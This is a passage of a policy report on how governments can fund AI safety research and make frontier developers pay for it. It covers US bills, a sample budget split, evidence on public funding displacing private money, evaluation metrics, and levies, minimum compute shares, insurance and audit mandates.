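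Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would also write the centre into law and require it to support research that assesses and reduces safety risks. Officials couldn't use information a company shares with the centre to regulate that company, which may make companies more open but would leave regulators without some of the best evidence. The bill authorises $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, about what it already receives. Other parts of the bill cover prizes, a research programme at the Department of Energy and the national computing resource for academics.

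| Proposal | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon's research plan | $40 million a year for the fellowship | Partly matched by AI Forge; the fellowship doesn't appear to have started |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus setup | A proposal; the centre's allocation was still about $10 million in 2026 |
| S. 3336 | $10 million over five years | Still in the Senate homeland security committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) |
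| S. 3952 | Depends on later appropriations | Referred to the Senate commerce committee in February |
| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2027 | Introduced in the House as H.R. 8516, the number given in Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* |

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors can introduce them again, but committees will have to start over.

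Smaller measures can disappear too. In July 2025 Senator Brian Schatz submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have directed DARPA to study hidden behaviour in AI models and share what it could, but it contained no money. The Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense* shows that the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for later debate.

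### Dividing $100 million

Suppose an invented country has $100 million a year for safety research. It already has a testing institute, a few strong universities and access agreements with some frontier developers. It might divide the money like this:

| Instrument | Annual sum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive grants | $35 million | Most of the neglected problems need several approaches, and universities can start now. $5 million is for fast grants |
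| Institute research | $25 million | Its staff can study unreleased models. Testing has a separate budget |
| Mission programme | $20 million | One director works on supervising AI agents, which needs several teams to build compatible tools |
| Shared fund | $12 million | Partners must at least match this, so it brings $24 million of research |
| Replication and evaluation | $5 million | Independent teams repeat the most important results |
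| Prizes | $3 million | One robustness competition, with money for poorer entrants |

These shares are judgements, and another country should choose differently. Building an institute could take years, so a country without one might put most of that $25 million into grants at first. A country with only three or four safety researchers would probably do better to join another government's shared fund than to run its own competitions.

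The prize gets the smallest share because judges can reliably score work on only a few safety problems. The institute gets less than the grants because a single management team's mistakes can affect all of its projects at once. The shared fund is attractive only if partners bring new money. A foundation's $12 million match adds nothing if the foundation had already planned to spend that money on the same projects.

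The agency needs to plan the timing of its grants as carefully as it divides its budget. If it spent the $30 million for ordinary grants on 60 three-year projects, at $500,000 a year each, it would have nothing for new applicants until the fourth year. It could instead start with 20 one-year grants, 20 two-year grants and 20 three-year grants, so that 20 places would open every year from then on.

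### Displacement of private money

A public grant may replace money that someone else would have spent. Economists have studied this most closely in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the basic research that drug companies build on.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) found that an extra $10 million of NIH grants led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies, after allowing for any research the grants displaced. The study relied on NIH budgeting rules that sometimes led the agency to fund a proposal on one disease while rejecting an equally good one on another. *Does Public Scientific Research Complement Private Investment in Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry?* (Toole, 2007) estimated that a dollar of public basic research brought in about $8 of company research,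 but only after eight years.

Another study of NIH grants is less encouraging. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, produced only about one extra paper in five years. Many of the applicants who missed out found money elsewhere, so the NIH was partly displacing other funders.

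Results also vary by who receives the money. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that US grants to small firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Defence research looks better. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) found that 10% more government-funded research led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed the literature and reported that about a third of the studies had found that public funding displaced private spending.

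The comparison with medicine supports grants for basic AI safety research in universities more than grants to companies, but alignment theory is hard to sell, which weakens the comparison.

The shortage of researchers is a further problem. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a large part of extra American research spending went into higher wages, and that studies that ignored this had overestimated the benefits by 30–50%. The effect could be strong in AI safety because the field has so few experienced people. Paying to train newcomers should therefore do less harm than outbidding other employers for experienced staff.

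### Stop-start budgets

A government that funds research generously for two years and then stops may lose most of what it paid for. Researchers take other jobs, and doctoral students can't pause their work until the next budget.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines laboratories that depended on one main NIH grant. When renewal came more than 30 days late, the staff's chance of not working in the United States rose by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country for good. Among staff who kept working in the United States, those from the interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than others. A funding cut would probably do more damage than these delays.

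Fast growth in funding can also cause problems. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let it level off. Universities had hired researchers and put up buildings during the increase, so more people were soon competing for money that no longer grew, and a smaller share of applications succeeded.

AI Forge could create such gaps because its awards last 12 months. Suppose a team spends $1.5 million in its first year, applies again when it has results, and waits six months for a decision. It would need about $750,000 from another source to keep everyone employed. An agency can prevent this by deciding on renewals before the first award ends, or by offering short bridging grants.

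Legislatures can rarely promise money far in advance, but they can approve budgets for several years at a time, as Britain does for its institute, and let agencies carry unspent money forward. An agency that must spend everything by a fixed date will fund weak proposals in the final month.

### Judging the results

Counts of papers, grants and partners measure only how active a programme was. To judge whether it was worth the money, officials should collect five kinds of evidence, and plan for most of them before the first call for proposals opens.

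**Additionality** is the research that happened only because of the programme. Agencies can measure it with a lottery among proposals of similar quality. Suppose reviewers rate 40 proposals as equally good and the agency has money for 20. It picks 20 at random, and two years later it finds that eight of the other 20 went ahead with different funding. About eight of the funded projects would probably have gone ahead without the programme too, so about 12 were additional. If each funded project cost $500,000, the agency spent about $833,000 per additional project.

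Grants need to arrive quickly because the model a researcher plans to study may be obsolete before a slow grant arrives. Agencies usually publish the date of an award, but a university can then wait months for a signed contract. Agencies should report the typical and longest waits from application to payment.

**Independence from companies** is harder to quantify, but officials can record how many reviewers have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one, which projects depend on a company's permission, and whether anyone asked a researcher to delay or change a paper. They should also look more closely at any programme that never produces findings unwelcome to its sponsors.

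**Use of the findings** means somebody changed what they did because of the research. A developer might adopt a new safeguard, or a testing institute might add a method to its routine evaluations. AI Forge's final demonstrations to its council could help get findings used, since the government sponsors include military services that may want the results. But theory can take many years to become useful, so officials shouldn't apply this measure to every grant after 12 months.

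**Replication** shows whether a result holds when someone else tries it. The second team should use a different model, and preferably attack the method as a determined opponent would. The $5 million for replication in the budget above would pay for 20 replications a year at $250,000 each, enough to cover the findings that developers or regulators most want to rely on.

Safety scores need special care because they can rise when a model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many models and found that scores on many safety tests closely followed the models' general abilities. For example, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthfulness, even if nobody has worked on making it honest.

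Suppose a research group receives a grant to make models more truthful and tests its method on an old model and a new, more capable one. The figures are invented percentages of true answers.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 64% |
| New model | 72% | 75% |

The group could report a rise from 60% to 75% over the three-year grant, but 12 of those 15 points came from the new model, which the developer would have built anyway. The method added four points to the old model and three to the new one. Officials should therefore ask for results with and without the method on the same model, and repeat the test when a more capable model comes out. If the gain shrinks each time, developers may soon have no need for the method. If the gain holds up on harder questions and stronger models, the grant has probably paid for something that companies' ordinary progress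 would not have produced.

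## How governments can make companies fund or buy safety work

Governments can make companies report what they spend on safety research, spend more on it, pay into a common fund, or buy insurance and audits. Apart from tax credits, these measures cost the public budget little. But each has a loophole that lets a company comply without doing more safety research.

| Measure | Market failure it addresses | How a company could comply without more safety research |
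|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety spending | Buyers and investors can't see how much a company invests in safety | Count ordinary product work as safety |
| Minimum share for safety | In a race, a company that spends more on safety may fall behind | Relabel existing work, or run pointless experiments |
| Levy for a research fund | Rivals benefit from research they didn't pay for | Pay the levy and cut its own safety research |
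| Tax credit | A company gets only part of the value of its research | Claim for work it would have done anyway |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Accidents harm outsiders and can cost more than the company is worth | Insure itself through a subsidiary |
| Required audits | Buyers and officials can't judge safety themselves | Hire a lenient auditor, or set itself easy rules |

### Disclosure

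A law could require frontier developers to publish their safety spending every year, which none appears to do now. The figure would be hard to interpret without rules for calculating total spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the costs and computing that go into a finished system. Suppose a company spends $700 million on a large model whose only purpose is to produce training data for a smaller one, $270 million on the smaller model and $30 million on safety. Safety is 3% of its total spending, but would appear to be 10% if the company left out the large model.

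Companies should also separately report work that helps both safety and capability, so readers can see how much of the safety share also improves products.

AI companies used to publish more about their research. Fist and colleagues want them to do so again, and cite OpenAI's detailed description in 2020 of GPT-3's design, training and data. Disclosure leads to more safety research only if customers, investors or employees react to what they read.

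### A minimum share of research

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's $19.18 billion R&D budget for 2025 would have been $6.4 billion, about three and a half times what philanthropic funders may commit to AI safety in 2026. Hiring 500 new researchers at $600,000 each would use less than a twentieth of that, so most of the money would have to go on computing. Some could also go to work such as fixing biased hiring software, which could count as ethical use.

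Requiring every company to do a minimum amount of safety work deals with the race between them better than a voluntary promise, because the rule would bind all of them. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team, which it broke, placed no obligation on its rivals.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. These minimums would limit capability research, because all three uses need the same chips. For example, if customers had to get at least 50% and safety research at least 20%, capability research could get at most 30%. Gan reports that the plan also limits which models companies may use for research and sets a monthly ceiling on risk.

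Requiring companies to devote a share of their computing to safety can have different results from requiring a share of their budget. Theorists are paid high salaries but use few chips, so a computing rule would give a company little credit for hiring them.

A government also has to decide which companies to cover. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that rules for frontier AI could apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. That approach suits a minimum share, because much safety research isn't tied to a single model. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), defines a "large frontier developer" by its revenue and the computing behind its model. The company and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so it couldn't escape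 the definition by moving sales to a sister company.

### Where the computing should come from

Extra computing for safety has to come from computing that would otherwise serve customers or capability research. In the November 2026 version of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan works out which source would hurt customers less for the same reduction in risk.

The model has one company with a growing stock of chips. Capability research takes AI from automating programming to surpassing top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk. Customers benefit from more chips and better models, but each extra chip is worth less to them than the last. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting the services customers lose and the delay to any new capability.

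| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the endpoint at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as an alternative | AI Futures Project example for the 75% |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | AI Futures Project estimate of a rival's catch-up time |
| Growth of computing | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, but close to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |
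| Starting shares | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Services customers may lose | 11.5% of what they would get in the 18 months | Gan's choice |

As in Gan's model of the race, only half of safety learning depends on computing:

Speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

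If the chips for safety research are taken from customers, new capabilities arrive on time but customers get less service in the meantime. If they are taken from capability research, each percentage point delays the endpoint by about three days. The delay leaves more time for safety research, so a point taken from capability research lowers risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once it reaches the endpoint. If customers could use all those chips, their share would rise from 45% to 95%, and they would lose a lot by waiting. If they couldn't use any, their share would stay at 45% and they would lose much less. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5%. Above it, taking the extra safety computing from customers does less harm than taking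 it from capability research. Below it, capability research should contribute too.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers pay, with constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, then falling | The rest | 51.0% | None |
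| Capability research pays, if customers can't use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Early safety work does more good because its results protect against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less by it, because models are still weaker and there are fewer chips. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the early policy lowers it to 14%.

Whether the extra computing for safety should come from customers or capability research is much less certain. If customers may lose more than about 30% of their services, capability research becomes the cheaper source in both cases, because customers have so few chips left. The same happens if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing spending in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that extra safety computing there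 should come from capability research. However, the other 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

The break-even point also depends on how quickly extra chips lose value to customers. If their value falls faster, the break-even point rises to 240%, so capability research should always contribute. If it falls more slowly, the break-even point drops to 43%, so customers should contribute in both cases. Gan chose the middle curve rather than estimating it from data. Officials therefore can't use the percentages to set a minimum, but they can use the model to decide what to measure first, especially how companies divide their computing.

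Even with a fixed minimum for safety, the company chooses where the extra resources come from. At the start of Gan's example, safety gets 5 of the 55 percentage points used for research, or 9% of research. The company could raise that share to a third in several ways, and the table applies Gan's equations to each.

| How the company reaches a third | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Safety learning | Delay |
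|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes chips from capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 46% faster | 1.8 months |
| Takes chips from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 62% faster | None |
| Relabels capability research | 36.7% on paper | 18.3% on paper | 45% | Unchanged | None |

The AI Futures Project proposes a separate minimum for customers, which would rule out the second option if it were set above 25%. Ruling out the third would require inspecting the work.

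### A levy for shared research

A levy makes every company contribute to research that all of them can use. In the earlier example of five companies and a $10 million method for detecting false answers, a levy of $2 million each would fund the method, and no company could leave the others to pay for it.

Suppose a company sells 500 million monthly subscriptions a year at $20 each, for revenue of $10 billion. A 1% levy costs it $100 million. If it raises its price by 12 cents and loses no customers, it recovers $60 million. Its pre-tax profit falls by the other $40 million, so at a 25% tax rate it pays $10 million less in tax.

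| Who ends up paying | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers, through higher prices | $60 million |
| Shareholders, through lower profits | $30 million |
| The government, through lost tax | $10 million |

The company can pass on more of the levy if its rivals pay it too, and less if customers can easily switch to a supplier that doesn't pay it. If the company makes a loss and pays no profit tax, shareholders bear the whole $40 million. The fund may also add less research than it pays for. If the company cuts its own safety research by $30 million because the fund pays for similar work, the levy adds only $70 million of research.

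A levy on revenue treats careful and careless companies alike. Trout criticises an American oil spill fund for the same reason. Most of the fund's money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel, so it compensates victims but doesn't reward companies for preventing spills. He considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A levy on the computing used for capability research would at least make the dangerous activity more expensive, but officials would have to tell capability research apart from safety research.

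### Tax credits

A tax credit pays companies to do more of their own research, and its cost depends heavily on how much existing work it covers. Suppose a 20% credit leads a company to raise its yearly safety spending from $500 million to $550 million. If the credit covers all of that spending, the government gives up $110 million in tax revenue to get $50 million of new research. If it covers only the increase, the government gives up $10 million.

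An ordinary tax credit does nothing for a company with no profits to tax, so it would exclude some frontier developers unless the government paid them the credit in cash. Tax credits also give companies the strongest reason to relabel other work as safety work, because every dollar they relabel reduces their tax.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Compulsory insurance adds another company that loses money in a disaster and therefore has a reason to prevent one. Trout proposes requiring this insurance only for the few most advanced developers, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude those risks, and developers could not insure themselves through subsidiaries.

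After talking with insurers, Trout expected that few would offer cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to set up a mutual, an insurance company that they own together. If they failed to agree, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly.

An insurer that covers several developers can have reason to fund safety research that separate insurers wouldn't. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year. A $30 million research project that halves each developer's risk for a year would save a shared insurer $50 million. Five separate insurers would save only $10 million each, so none would pay for the project alone. Trout describes compulsory membership of a mutual insurer as, in effect, a joint venture in safety research.

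American nuclear power offers a partial precedent for using insurance to promote safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor operators formed a mutual insurance company. Its members must belong to the industry's inspection institute, and the inspections affect their premiums. Pollution insurance appears to have reduced the risk of catastrophic leaks but sometimes made companies less careful about small, frequent ones.

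Insurers have little loss data for AI disasters, so they would struggle to set a fair price for each developer. Tomei and colleagues add that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses in several industries at once. Trout replies that insurers can still refuse cover to companies that don't take specified precautions.

Trout is enthusiastic about insurance, but he writes that public grants "remain essential" for exploratory research. Insurers have a reason to study how to control AI agents or test models for dangerous abilities, because their customers already sell these systems. But they have little reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that wouldn't affect any of their current policies.

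The law can also discourage insurers from funding research. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with normal practice in its industry. If research improves normal practice, it exposes every policyholder that hasn't adopted the improvement to negligence claims, so a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer not to fund the research. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

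### Audits and the market for assurance

Insurance creates demand for safety checks indirectly, whereas an audit law requires companies to buy them. Several governments have begun to develop this market:

- Illinois's SB 315 covers audits of AI developers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* names it, with laws from California and New York, as a model for Congress.
- California's AB 1405 covers a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help buyers find an auditor, but doesn't by itself make anyone hire one.
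- Britain's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, though the October 2026 package gave the roadmap no separate funding line.
- Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised that independent auditors would assess their internal controls. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set aside any computing for safety research. It is also voluntary, so auditors can't count on the work continuing.

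OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*. The blueprint appeared alongside the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which provides for licensed "independent verification organizations" that would check whether a developer follows the law and whether its safety framework is adequate. The draft defines an adequate framework as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

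Checking whether a company follows its own framework is much easier. Researchers at GovAI, a nonprofit, have developed methods for such reviews, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. But a company can pass by promising little or changing its promises. ARI accuses developers of retreating from safety commitments and reports allegations that they reinterpreted their own requirements. It wants the government to set the standards, and ARI (2026) also calls for independent assurance that companies meet them.

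To judge adequacy, an auditor would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable method for that. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked developing audit protocols seventh among the most important tasks in AI security. Some of the co-authors work for a company that sells audits and acknowledge that it could profit from this recommendation. Still, the ranking suggests that laws may require audits before auditors know how to do them well.

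A law that makes developers buy audits may not lead to better tests, because an old method may be enough to produce the required report. If ten developers each buy an audit for $3 million a year, auditors earn $30 million, but an auditor who spends some of that on a better test may lose clients to one whose test is cheaper or easier to pass. Rivals can copy the better test once it is public, and if it stays secret, other researchers can't check it. Auditors may also hire away the people who would have developed new methods.

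Governments can improve the incentives by choosing the auditor themselves or by requiring auditors to publish their methods after a delay. A 10% fee on each audit would raise $3 million a year for independent research on better tests.

### Cost, foreign competition and relabelling

Companies will object to the cost of these measures. The objection is reasonable for an immediate minimum of one third, which would require billions of dollars of research before there were enough researchers to do it, but a government can start much lower. A 1% levy on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would have cost $130 million, less than 1% of what the company spent on research and development that year.

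Companies may also warn that the rules will help foreign rivals. A levy can apply to all AI sold in the country, so foreign companies pay it too, but it won't affect what they sell elsewhere. In Gan's model, none of the policies in the results table delays progress by more than 1.2 months, compared with an assumed lead of about a year. That makes the warning less persuasive, but Gan doesn't model how a rival would respond. Gan also assumes that the company's stock of chips keeps growing at the same rate, but a company that serves fewer customers earns less and may buy fewer chips.

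The hardest objection to answer is that companies will relabel ordinary work as safety research. Auditors can inspect a random sample of projects, but only if companies keep records. Anthropic told investors that it plans its computing as a single pool rather than by task, and it based its estimate of a 6% safety share on best-effort labels. A regulator would have to require companies to label their work regularly before it could enforce a minimum. It could then separately count projects that help both safety and capability, and give them little or no credit towards the minimum.

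In Gan's tests, a regulator gained more from knowing whether safety work also speeds up capabilities than from knowing whether the work is unusually unproductive. This supports using the first audits to identify which safety projects also speed up capabilities. A government could also let companies meet part of their required minimum by paying for outside research, as long as an independent body chose the projects and the researchers could publish the results.
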